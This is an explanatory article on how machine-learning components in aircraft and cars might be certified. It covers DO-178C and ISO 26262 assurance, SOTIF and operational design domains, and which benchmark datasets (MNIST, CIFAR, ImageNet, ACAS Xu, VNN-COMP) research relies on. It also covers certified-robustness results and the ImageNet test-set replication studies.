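# Benchmark datasets and the certification of machine learning in aviation and cars

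## Certification and software learned from data

Certification is a procedure in which a third party gives written assurance that a product, process or service meets specified requirements. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) uses this definition for both aircraft and cars, since a failure in either can kill. Engineers now want to use machine learning in both. A typical example is a neural network that finds the runway ahead of a landing aircraft, or a pedestrian ahead of a car, in a camera image. Before such a network may steer a vehicle, someone has to show that it is safe, and much of the evidence consists of the images used to train and test it. Researchers usually compare methods on benchmarks, which are shared tasks with fixed data or models and a fixed scoring method. Many benchmarks consist of handwritten digits or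 photographs from the web, and it is far from obvious that a good result on them should count as evidence when an authority decides whether to certify an aircraft.

The third party that certifies a large aeroplane is an aviation authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and other firms, describes a looser arrangement for cars. A new vehicle model must meet national and international norms before it goes on sale, but no authority certifies its equipment separately, and manufacturers adopt the standards for electronics voluntarily.

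### From requirement to test

Assurance in aviation starts with how bad a failure would be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on large aeroplanes, sorts failures into five classes and gives the highest acceptable probability for each. The class normally determines the software level, from E to A, though a redundant design can sometimes lower the level of a single part. The level determines how thoroughly developers must test the code.

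| Effect of the failure | Acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | No requirement | E | No requirement |
| Minor | About 10⁻³ or less | D | No requirement |
| Major | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C | Every statement |
| Hazardous | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B | Every statement and both outcomes of every decision |
| Catastrophic (multiple fatalities) | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A | The same, plus the separate effect of every condition |

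The probabilities apply to failures of whole systems, and nobody derives such a number for a program by testing it. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that the statistics used for physical devices do not carry over to software. Engineers can measure the rate at which a bolt wears out, but a faulty line of code fails only on the inputs that trigger it, and it fails on them every time. So the authorities judge software by how rigorously people made and checked it.

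The rules for developing airborne software are in DO-178C, a 2011 document from the industry body RTCA. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA accepts it as one way, though not the only way, to show compliance. EASA has a matching text for Europe. Developers first write high-level requirements, then refine them into low-level ones detailed enough to program from, then write the code. They record every link so that an auditor can trace any requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.

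Testers have to write the tests from the requirements. A tester who works from the code tends to assume its output is correct, and won't notice a requirement that the programmer forgot. Once every requirement has its tests, a second analysis identifies which parts of the code those tests have run, because code they haven't run may do something the requirements don't call for.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a test coverage requirement that applies at Level A, requires testers to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For example, a warning might be meant to sound if the landing gear is up (A) or the flaps are in the wrong position (B). One test in which only A is true and another in which neither is true would produce both outcomes, but both tests would still pass if the programmer had left B out. Adding a third test in which only B is true satisfies MC/DC,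 because the tests with only A or only B true each differ from the test with neither true in a single condition.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n inputs, while testing every possible combination requires 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues cite airborne code in which single decisions have 36 or more conditions. At a hundred tests per second, running every combination of 36 inputs would take almost 22 years, but MC/DC can be achieved with 37 tests.

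The counterpart for road vehicles is ISO 26262, a voluntary standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It too has layered requirements, links between them and tests at several levels. Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, compared the two standards for the US road safety agency and found that they measure risk differently. Under DO-178C, the rigour required for software depends only on how severe the effects of a failure would be. Under ISO 26262, engineers also weigh exposure (how often the dangerous driving situation occurs) and controllability (whether the driver or others can still avert the harm). The three ratings together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the strictest, the reverse of the order used in aviation.

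### Hazards without a fault

Both documents deal with software that departs from what its designers intended, but a car can also cause an accident while doing exactly what its designers specified. Working groups revising ISO 26262 from 2016 to 2018 ran into this problem, which led to a separate standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) lists causes of such hazards, including a function that cannot correctly perceive its surroundings and an algorithm that handles variations in its sensor input poorly. It notes that these causes are particularly relevant to machine learning.

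A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a limit on what the technology can do. A triggering condition is a circumstance in which that insufficiency leads to dangerous behaviour. ISO (2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard, although the hardware is working and the program has run as written. The functional insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle from that angle.

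Engineers who apply the standard sort driving scenarios by whether they are safe and whether they are known in advance, then try to shrink the unsafe groups. The unknown unsafe group is the hardest to shrink, because nobody can write a test for a scenario that nobody has thought of. One answer is to collect data from a great deal of driving. Delseny and colleagues recount that, for emergency braking, engineers can take the rate of rear-end collisions in cars without the system, require the hazard the system introduces to be rarer than that, and calculate how many kilometres of data they need to show it.

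Tambon and colleagues objected that the 2019 version contained no strict criteria for the known weaknesses of learned models, such as their handling of inputs unlike anything in the training data. ISO replaced that version in 2022 and has listed the replacement for revision since October 2025. The standard applies only to road vehicles. The FAA has a related but more general requirement for aeroplanes. The applicant must show that equipment works properly throughout the aircraft's normal operating envelope, including in the turbulence and rain it can reasonably be expected to meet.

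### Where learned software breaks the chain

Programmers of conventional software write rules for the machine to follow, whereas machine learning derives rules from examples. For the runway finder, developers collect n pairs (xᵢ, uᵢ), where xᵢ is an image and uᵢ is its label, such as the positions of the runway's four corners. They choose a type of network, which computes a function h that depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. They also choose a loss L, which measures how far an answer is from the label. Training is a search for weights that minimise the average loss over the examples, (1/n) Σ L(h(xᵢ), uᵢ). Delseny and colleagues consider only systems whose training ends before the product enters service, so that an assessor at least has a fixed system to examine.

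"Find the runway" is still a good high-level requirement, but nobody can write low-level requirements that specify, pixel by pixel, what a runway looks like through haze at dusk. If someone could, machine learning would be unnecessary. Networks with a few numerical inputs, such as those for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, are easier to specify. For runway detection, the labelled images take the place of the missing low-level requirements. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) write in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* that the data "encode the requirements we wish to be embodied in our ML model". A specification therefore has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code.

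Code coverage also means little for a neural network. The program that runs the network consists largely of loops of multiplications, additions and simple comparisons, so one image is enough to run almost every statement, and a few more will satisfy MC/DC. Developers can therefore report full coverage while knowing almost nothing about whether the network finds runways. That depends on its weights, and no individual weight can be traced to a requirement.

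Suppose that every runway in the training images has clean white markings at its near end. A network that responds only to those markings would fit the images perfectly, but it would miss a runway whose markings are covered by snow. A code review would not find a bug, because the mistake was that no one required the data to include snow-covered runways.

Delseny and colleagues divide the difference between a trained network and the ideal function into three parts. Approximation error arises when no function of the chosen type is good enough, and optimisation error arises when training doesn't find the best weights. Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample of the possible inputs. The snow-covered runway is an example of estimation error, which neither a larger network nor longer training would reliably fix.

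In 2021 Tambon and colleagues concluded that no certification method, as they defined it, existed for machine learning, but regulators and standards bodies have since been writing rules specific to AI.

### What the data have to match

If data supply part of the specification, engineers need a way to specify what the data should contain. Before anyone builds the component, they state its intended function, which is what it is required to do. For the runway finder, that might be to locate the runway's four corners to within two pixels from three nautical miles out. They then define the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to work. ISO includes conditions of place, time and environment, as well as the state of the system, such as its speed. An ODD for the runway finder would list the airports, the weather, the hours of the day, the angles of approach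 and the camera.

Developers fit a model's weights to a training set and use a separate test set to estimate how often the model errs on images it was not trained on. Ashmore and colleagues want the two sets produced independently of each other, and they allow the test set to include cases chosen to check a particular point.

A test set can fall short of the ODD in two ways. Representativeness is how closely the proportions of conditions in the data match those in operation, and completeness is how fully the data cover the ODD, including its rare parts. Improving one can worsen the other. As a hypothetical example, suppose the runway finder fails on 0.1% of ordinary images and 20% of images with a low sun straight ahead, and low-sun images make up 0.5% of those in service. The true failure rate is then 0.995 × 0.1% + 0.005 × 20%, or about 0.2%. A test set with no low-sun images would give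 0.1%, half the true rate. A test set with half low-sun images would reveal the weakness, but its raw failure rate would be about 10%, fifty times the true rate. Testers can correct for this by weighting each condition by its frequency in operation, if they know it.

Low sun is close to being an edge case, a rare situation at or near the limits of the ODD. Edge cases are slow to collect because they are rare. Another problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Shift can be present on the first day, if the training images all came from one country, or appear years later, when an airport changes its lights or a supplier changes the camera.

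### Two uses of a dataset

People use datasets to compare methods, and they also use them to support a claim about one product. The requirements are very different.

Ten research groups might compare their detectors by training them on the same images, running them on the same test set and ranking them by score. The data must be the same for everyone and hard enough to reveal differences between the detectors. Data that are easier than real life do little harm, as long as they are easier for all ten detectors to a similar degree.

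A claim about a product is narrower than a ranking of models and more demanding, because the figure itself has to be right. The claim might be that a particular network, used with a particular camera and aircraft, misses the runway on fewer than a stated share of approaches within its operational design domain (ODD). If ten detectors all score 99% on the test set and 90% in service, their ranking may still hold, but any claim that relied on the 99% is false. Under ISO 21448, such a claim can be judged against an acceptance criterion, which engineers might derive from traffic statistics as one accident per given number of kilometres. A benchmark score is not evidence that a product meets such a criterion unless someone has shown that the benchmark's images match the conditions of use.

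The three best-known image collections in machine learning were all made for research. MNIST, which Yann LeCun and colleagues assembled in the 1990s to test programs that read handwriting, has 70,000 grey images of single digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, also in ten classes, including "airplane" and "automobile". CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in a hundred classes. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton drew both sets from a larger collection of tiny web pictures, for research on how networks learn visual features. ImageNet has over 14 million web photographs in more than 20,000 categories. Fei-Fei Li and colleagues began it to give research on object recognition a larger and more varied supply of pictures. Most papers use a part of it with 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training images, which researchers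 commonly crop to 224 by 224 pixels. The 1,000 classes include neither "runway" nor "pedestrian". None of these collections has an ODD, so there are no defined operating conditions that its images could be shown to represent.

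## Literature reviews: the datasets researchers use

MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet don't represent driving or flight, but this matters little if researchers working towards certification rarely use them. A systematic literature review is one way to find out. Reviewers search databases by fixed rules, select papers by stated criteria and record the same facts about each one. Tambon and colleagues did this for papers published between January 2015 and September 2020. Their review came out as a preprint in 2021 and in the journal *Automated Software Engineering* in 2022.

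### From 13,464 search hits to 217 papers

The reviewers searched titles, abstracts and keywords for terms related to machine learning, safety, and cars or aircraft. Searching for "certification" alone was not very useful because it also returned papers about educational certificates. Seven databases returned 13,464 hits, which the reviewers cut down in stages.

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Hits from seven databases | 13,464 |
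| After filtering Google Scholar's results and removing duplicates | 2,916 |
| After two reviewers read the titles and abstracts from Google Scholar | 1,463 |
| After two reviewers applied the inclusion and exclusion criteria | 249 |
| After full reading, quality scoring and a search of reference lists | 217 |

A paper qualified if it presented either a way of making a learned system comply with a safety standard or a general technique that might help, for instance by making models more robust or easier to interpret. The reviewers excluded papers that only improved accuracy and techniques that work only in another field, such as medicine. Two of them judged the 1,463 papers separately, disagreed about 300, and accepted 86 of those after discussion. More than a third of the 249 papers kept at that stage were borderline, so a different pair of reviewers might well have chosen differently.

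Reviewers then scored each paper from 0 to 2 on a list of questions. For general techniques, one question was whether the technique could help to certify a safety-critical system, and another was whether its authors had tried it on a transport system. A paper needed an average of at least 1 on these two questions. A paper that scored 2 on the first and 0 on the second would pass, so the review could include a method tested only on handwritten digits.

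### Which datasets the papers used

Tambon and colleagues counted how many papers used each dataset. MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet were the most common. The driving datasets included Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes mostly from German cities, and several sets of traffic signs. The most common non-image benchmark was ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. Only about a fifth of the datasets were directly related to driving or aviation.

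The reviewers thought the research datasets were popular because the images are easy to interpret and it is straightforward to train and test a model on them. For example, anyone can see when a network has mistaken a 7 for a 1. The images are also small, with 784 numbers in an MNIST image and 3,072 in a CIFAR image, compared with 150,528 in an ImageNet photograph cropped to the usual size. A researcher can test an idea on MNIST in minutes on an ordinary computer, then compare the result with hundreds of published ones.

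Tambon and colleagues considered these datasets useful for introducing new ideas, but of "quite limited" relevance for evaluating techniques meant for aircraft or cars. They discuss detectors that flag inputs unlike the training data. Researchers typically train a network on MNIST and check whether the detector can pick out images from notMNIST, a set of letters. This is a reasonable way to compare detectors, but it can't guarantee that a detector will work in service, where the unfamiliar inputs may look nothing like letters.

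Few papers proposed a direct route to certification, which the reviewers defined as a general framework for certifying learned systems. An early version of the review counts 18 such papers, or 8%, although its appendix lists only 14. Some of these papers set out structured safety arguments or examined how ISO 26262 could apply to a learned component. Others placed the component inside a conventional system that monitors it and switches to a backup when something goes wrong. According to one such paper, only the recovery mechanism would then need certification. The reviewers found almost no detailed case studies in this group, so even the papers closest to certification give few examples of the data an assessor might accept.

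The reviewers thought that aviation seemed to have a standard dataset, ACAS Xu, but that no driving dataset was as widely used. ACAS Xu is a dataset only in a loose sense, since it consists of 45 trained networks, each with five numerical inputs, and ten properties for a proof method to confirm or refute. It has no images and no test set, so researchers can't use it to estimate how often a runway detector errs.

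Driving, by contrast, has many datasets, but researchers have not agreed on one. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset as widely used. It checks the documentation of each against the data properties listed in ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles. It finds explicit information on properties such as traceability and correctness, but less on completeness and representativeness, which matter most for a safety claim.

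### Limits of the count

The one-fifth figure is a share of dataset uses, not of papers, and many papers use several datasets. For example, a paper that tests a method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ACAS Xu adds two uses of research images and one of aviation data. The share of papers that use at least one driving or aviation dataset could therefore be well above a fifth.

The chart also leaves out every dataset that appeared in three or fewer papers, which probably removes more driving and aviation data than research images. About 40% of the papers had authors or funding from industry, and a company's own recordings are likely to appear in only one or two papers. If Tambon and colleagues took their one-fifth figure from the chart, the true share is probably higher. They have put a replication package on GitHub, and a recount that includes the rare datasets would be the best way to settle this.

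Counting papers does not measure their influence either. A paper that starts a line of research counts the same as one that nobody reads, and an idea first tried on MNIST may later prove useful in an aircraft. The count is good evidence of which datasets researchers had available for their experiments, but much weaker evidence of what manufacturers test on, since manufacturers publish little of that work.

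The search ended in September 2020, before much of the current literature was published. The number of papers had been rising every year, and most of the selected papers were from 2019 and 2020.

### Counts since 2020

A more recent review, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), covers 89 studies from one branch of the field, published between October 2017 and April 2025. Coverage-guided testing applies the idea of code coverage to neural networks. Testers measure how much of a network's internal behaviour a set of inputs has exercised, for example which artificial neurons have become active, and then generate new inputs to exercise more of it. The review lists six image datasets as the most used.

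| Dataset | Contents | Studies | Share of the 89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 64 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs in ten classes | 48 | 54% |
| ImageNet | Web photographs | 25 | 28% |
| SVHN | House numbers from street photographs | 16 | 18% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothes, in the format of MNIST | 11 | 12% |
| Udacity | Road images with steering angles | 9 | 10% |

Most studies used more than one dataset, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Only the last of the six comes from driving. The most common network was LeNet, a small 1990s design for reading digits, which appeared in 50 studies. The dataset shares can't be compared directly with the fifth that Tambon and colleagues reported, because they are shares of papers and cover a narrower subject. But they suggest that researchers didn't give up MNIST after 2020, at least in this branch. The results may favour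 older habits, however, because Guo and colleagues accepted preprints only if they had at least ten citations, which recent work has had less time to collect.

The two groups of reviewers also object to different things. Guo and colleagues are mainly concerned that the field relies so heavily on images, and they want more experiments with text, audio and tables. That is sensible advice for a method that is supposed to work on any network, but it would do little for the runway finder, which needs images of runways.

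MNIST is less dominant where researchers work with photographs. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) counts the datasets used in 56 papers on augmentation, the practice of making altered copies of images. ImageNet accounted for 18.56% of dataset uses, CIFAR-100 for 11.34% and CIFAR-10 for 10.31%, which is consistent with 18, 11 and 10 uses out of 97. The paper's own experiments also used about 20,000 real-world images from an industrial partner, March Networks. Those images are spread unevenly over 100 categories, whereas CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have roughly equal numbers in each class. Equal classes are convenient for comparing methods, but they rarely match the proportions found in real conditions.

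Two papers from 2026 give an idea of current practice, though two examples can't establish a trend. *FuzzInsight*, on coverage-guided testing, uses MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-100 and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 43 classes of road sign. It treats CIFAR-100 as a stand-in for "complex, large-scale benchmarks", although that dataset's images are only 32 pixels wide. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* lists MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and TaxiNet as standard benchmarks in the verification of neural networks. The last two come from transport. In TaxiNet, a network estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images.

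### The benchmarks of VNN-COMP 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for formal verification tools, which try to prove mathematically that a neural network has a given property. Researchers and companies propose the benchmarks, so the list shows which problems they want these tools to solve. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances in total. Each instance is one property to prove or refute for one network within a time limit.

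The benchmarks can be sorted by the field their inputs come from, with each benchmark counted once. A benchmark that draws on several sources is placed in the field that most of them come from, and one without a published description is classified by its name and stated application.

| Origin of the inputs | Benchmarks | Of which in the regular track | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research images, such as MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet | 9 | 9 | 1,122 |
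| Aviation | 6 | 3 | 414 |
| Driving | 4 | 2 | 155 |
| Other | 11 | 10 | 1,927 |

Aviation and driving account for a third of the benchmarks but only 16% of the instances. Without safeNLP, a text benchmark with 1,080 instances, their share of instances would be 22%. A few benchmarks could reasonably be classified differently. For example, one that involves flying a small drone is under "other" because it tests a controller's stability on a simplified model. Moving it to aviation would bring that category to seven benchmarks.

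The regular track contains the benchmarks on which at least half the teams voted to be scored. Five of its 24 benchmarks, or about a fifth, are from aviation and driving. So are five of the six in the extended track, which holds the less popular benchmarks. The teams may have had technical reasons for not choosing those five, since three of them were available only in a new file format. Tambon and colleagues also found a share of a fifth, but this is a coincidence, because they counted uses in published papers.

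The aviation group is less varied than its size suggests. Three of the six benchmarks are versions of ACAS Xu, and these three contain 286 of the 414 instances. The fourth concerns a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and the fifth involves predicting how long a mechanical component will last, using sensor readings taken in flight. The sixth comes from Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer.

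Of the four driving benchmarks, one concerns adaptive cruise control, another uses a network that generates pictures of a vehicle ahead, and two deal with traffic signs. The one based on GTSRB has 45 instances, but they come from only three photographs for each of three networks, with five sizes of disturbance applied to each photograph. A tool that solved all 45 would have proved something about disturbed versions of at most nine photographs.

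The "other" group includes power grids, malware, indoor robots and artificial problems, some of which have answers known in advance so that they can catch errors in the verification tools. safeNLP faced a similar difficulty to research on vehicles. The most popular dataset in its field consisted of film reviews, which have no clear connection with safety, so safeNLP instead uses medical queries and questions in which users ask a chatbot whether it is human.

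Research images remain common in the competition partly because proofs take more computation as images grow. Ladner and colleagues report time limits that total roughly six hours for each of three image benchmarks. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, with 3,072 input values per image, has 200 instances with a limit of 100 seconds each. The ImageNet benchmark, with about 150,000 values, has 18 instances with an average limit of 20 minutes. The Collins Aerospace benchmark, with 1.2 million values, has only six instances with an average limit of an hour. An ordinary two-megapixel colour camera produces about six million values per image.

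## Experiments on MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet

Experiments on handwritten digits can answer some small questions with little computation, such as whether a new method works at all, but they can't show that a runway detector is safe. *Error Forward-Propagation* (2018) tested an unusual way of sending error signals back through a network during training. The networks misread about 1.9% of the MNIST test digits. Guessing would get 90% wrong, so they had clearly learned something. On the images of clothes in Fashion-MNIST, the method got about 11% wrong.

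Comparisons on small images also take little compute, although MNIST has become too easy to be of much use for them. Xiao (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, cites accuracies above 99.7%, which leaves fewer than 30 errors in 10,000 test digits. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes MNIST as more of a sanity check than a benchmark.

Results on an easy dataset can also refute a general claim, since one counterexample is enough. One such claim would be that verification tools can confirm the robustness of any network that has undergone adversarial training, which means training on images that an attack program has altered to fool the network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes a network trained this way on MNIST that still read 98.97% of the digits correctly under a strong set of attacks. Yet a leading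 verification tool could not prove the network's robustness for any of the first ten digits within a limit of 1,000 seconds. The claim fails on MNIST's 28-by-28-pixel images, so there is no need to test it on images of runways.

This suggests an argument for starting with easy data. A method that can handle camera images should also handle digits, so failure on digits is a reason to drop a method, but success doesn't show that it can handle camera images. Research on local robustness provides the scores needed to test this argument, for the same methods on easier and harder data.

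### Local robustness of one digit

A network is locally robust at an image if its answer stays the same for every image within a set distance. Researchers usually also require the answer to be correct. Let x be an image with the correct label y, and let f(x)ᵢ be the score that the network gives to class i. The network passes at radius ε if

f(x′)_y > f(x′)ᵢ for every i ≠ y and every x′ with |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for all pixels j.

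An MNIST image has 784 pixels, each with one of 256 grey levels, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. Within a radius of 0.1, each pixel can become up to 25 levels lighter or darker, independently of the others. It can then take from 26 values if it is black to 51 if it is mid-grey. Even at 26 values per pixel, there are more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ possible images, too many to test one by one.

A verification tool instead calculates how far the score for 7 can fall relative to the score for each other digit. If the score for 7 stays above the other nine, the tool has proved the network robust at this image. De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that the time for an exact calculation can grow exponentially with network size. Networks in this field are therefore often small. One MNIST network in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order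 Cone Relaxations* (2026) has 166,406 adjustable parameters.

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, calculates a range for every value the network computes. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b from two pixels, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.2. At a radius of 0.1, a lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, so the result lies between 1.1 and 1.7. The tool passes these ranges from layer to layer until it has one for each of the ten final scores. If the score for 7 can't fall below 4.1 and no other score can rise above 3.8, the proof is complete. If the ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive. The ranges are wider than they need to be because the method ignores how neurons fed by the same pixels vary together.

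The resulting certificate applies to one network, one image and one radius. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a tool proves that the answer stays the same within the radius. Measuring it requires labels, which are not available in service, so a tool could at best show there that the network's answer is stable, not that it is correct.

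### The best certified accuracies

In June 2026 Melis and colleagues compared their method, AD-CERT, with earlier ones. Like most recent methods, it trains the network so that its robustness is easier to prove. One part of the loss penalises wide ranges in the interval calculation, and the other trains the network to give the same answers on attacked images as an adversarially trained "teacher" network gives on clean ones. The table shows the best certified result in each setting of the comparison. TinyImageNet is a version of ImageNet with smaller images and fewer classes.

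| Dataset | Radius | Best method | Correct on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 28.19% |

The results on photographs are far worse, even though the radii are much smaller. A radius of 8/255 is about 0.03, a tenth of the larger MNIST radius. At that radius, the network with the best certified accuracy misclassifies 45% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Training for provable robustness causes some of that error. AD-CERT's teacher, which has no robustness proofs, classifies 73.55% of the unaltered images correctly, compared with 53.69% for the network trained from it.

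Large radii are also more manageable on MNIST because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. At a radius of 0.3, a black pixel can't rise above 0.3 and a white one can't fall below 0.7, so a network that rounds every pixel to black or white undoes most of the disturbance. The same rounding would destroy much of the information in a photograph, which is in the intermediate shades. A good result on MNIST may therefore depend on its images having few intermediate shades, unlike camera images.

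The comparison suggests that a method's success on easy data is weak evidence of how well it will do on harder data. Plain interval training came within 0.3 points of the best certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 0.1, but was 9 points below the best on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255.

An outright failure on MNIST is a good reason to doubt a method, but a low rank among methods that all do well is not. SortNet, which uses an unusual type of network, had the lowest certified accuracy of the six methods at both MNIST radii, though at radius 0.1 it was only 0.39 percentage points behind the leader, or 39 digits out of 10,000. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, it came first, more than four points ahead of AD-CERT. A team that kept only the best methods on MNIST would have rejected it.

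Even an outright failure on an easy task is evidence against a method only if the task is easier in every way that matters to the method. For example, a detector that relies on movement between video frames can't work on still images of single digits, but its developers would learn nothing from that about how it performs on video.

### Other measures of distance

The results so far apply when the change to each pixel is limited separately. Other researchers limit the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On MNIST, a Euclidean radius of 1 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, and a radius of 2 is enough to turn four.

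One way to obtain Euclidean certificates is to limit how much a network's output can change when its input changes. If the output changes by at most K times the distance the input moves, K is a Lipschitz bound. For a two-class network that decides by the sign of f(x), the answer can't change within a distance of |f(x)|/K from x. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report in *LipNeXt* that earlier networks of this kind did markedly worse on ImageNet. They built versions with one to two billion parameters, which raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% at a radius of 1.

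Randomised smoothing averages a network's answers over many noisy copies of an image and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) lists earlier smoothing methods with certified accuracies on MNIST of up to 93% at radius 1 and 48% at radius 2. Its own method reaches 95% at radius 2, but this is not comparable with the 48% because it uses a different measure of radius, which matches the usual one only when the noise is the same for every pixel.

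A certificate for one measure of distance may offer little protection under another. A network in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) has a certified accuracy of 70.6% on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in an image, alters each value by less than one brightness level. The network's accuracy fell to 21.0% when attackers could change every value by eight levels, which moves an image about twelve times as far as the certificate covers.

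### Fog, glare and a moved camera

All of these measures treat an image as a list of numbers, and weather and movement change those numbers in ways that a small distance does not capture. A simple model of fog replaces each pixel value x with tx + (1 − t)A, where t is the share of light that gets through and A is the brightness of the fog. If the fog has a brightness of 0.8 and lets 70% of the light through, dark asphalt at 0.2 becomes 0.38. That change of 0.18 is almost six times the 8/255 radius. The asphalt would stay within that radius only in a faint haze that let through at least about 95% of the light.

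Glare can turn the same asphalt white, which changes its pixel values by 0.8. An insect on the lens covers only a few pixels but can change them completely. When a small camera movement shifts the image sideways by one pixel, a pixel at the edge of a white marking can drop from 0.9 to 0.2. A person would hardly notice the shift, but the new image is far outside any radius in the table.

A larger radius would not solve the problem. A radius of 0.18 would include the fog on the asphalt, but it would also let the values of neighbouring pixels move towards each other by 0.36 in total. That is enough to erase a faint runway edge, and no network could be expected to find the edge after that. Most of the other images within the radius would contain patterns of noise that no camera produces. A pixel radius works reasonably well for describing small independent errors in each pixel, such as some kinds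 of sensor noise.

*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) discusses earlier work arguing that robustness to small pixel changes and robustness to rotation or shifting are separate properties. If so, a developer can't infer one from the other and has to test both.

### The rebuilt test sets

Researchers can also test a network on newly collected images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, under conditions that should have favoured the networks. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original instructions for building each dataset as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the same collection of tiny web pictures, and two of the researchers labelled them. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from Flickr, uploaded at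 around the same time as the originals, and hired online workers to check them.

Every network did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table gives four examples, with the best network on each original test set listed first.

| Network | Original test set | New test set | Error rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.8 |
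| CIFAR-10: VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 2.2 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1.6 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 1.3 |

The networks ranked in almost the same order on the new test sets as on the old ones. On ImageNet, accuracy on the new test set was roughly 1.11 times the original accuracy minus 20.2 points, and on CIFAR-10 it was 1.69 times the original minus 72.7 points. The old test sets were therefore good for choosing a network but could not support a safety claim, since the error rate of the best CIFAR-10 network almost tripled on the new one.

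Recht and colleagues split the difference between the two error rates into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

L_S and L_S′ are the error rates on the old and new test sets. L_D and L_D′ are the rates the network would have on unlimited images from the same two sources. The last bracket comes from chance and should be within about one point with 10,000 images, so it can't account for an 11-point drop.

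The first bracket measures how far researchers had tuned their networks to the old test images over the years. Recent networks gained more on the new images than on the old ones, by factors of 1.11 and 1.69. They would have gained less if tuning were the main cause, so the remaining explanation is the middle bracket, a difference between the images themselves.

The workers' choices strongly affected the measured accuracy. At least ten workers reviewed each ImageNet candidate, and the share who accepted it as an example of its class is its selection frequency. The main test set matched the selection frequencies of the original images, and accuracy on it was an average of 11.8 points lower than on the originals. On a second set, whose images all had a frequency of at least 0.7, accuracy was 3.2 points lower. On a third, made up of the ten most frequently selected images in each class, it was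 2.1 points higher. All three sets had correct labels and came from the same pool of photographs, yet the results spanned about 14 points.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) argues that most of the drop came from a flaw in the matching. With only about ten workers per image, some difficult photographs get a high selection frequency by luck. The paper compares this to flipping every coin in a pile of fair coins ten times. A few will land heads every time and look just like two-headed coins. The Flickr pool contained more difficult photographs than ImageNet, so more of them passed the selection by luck.

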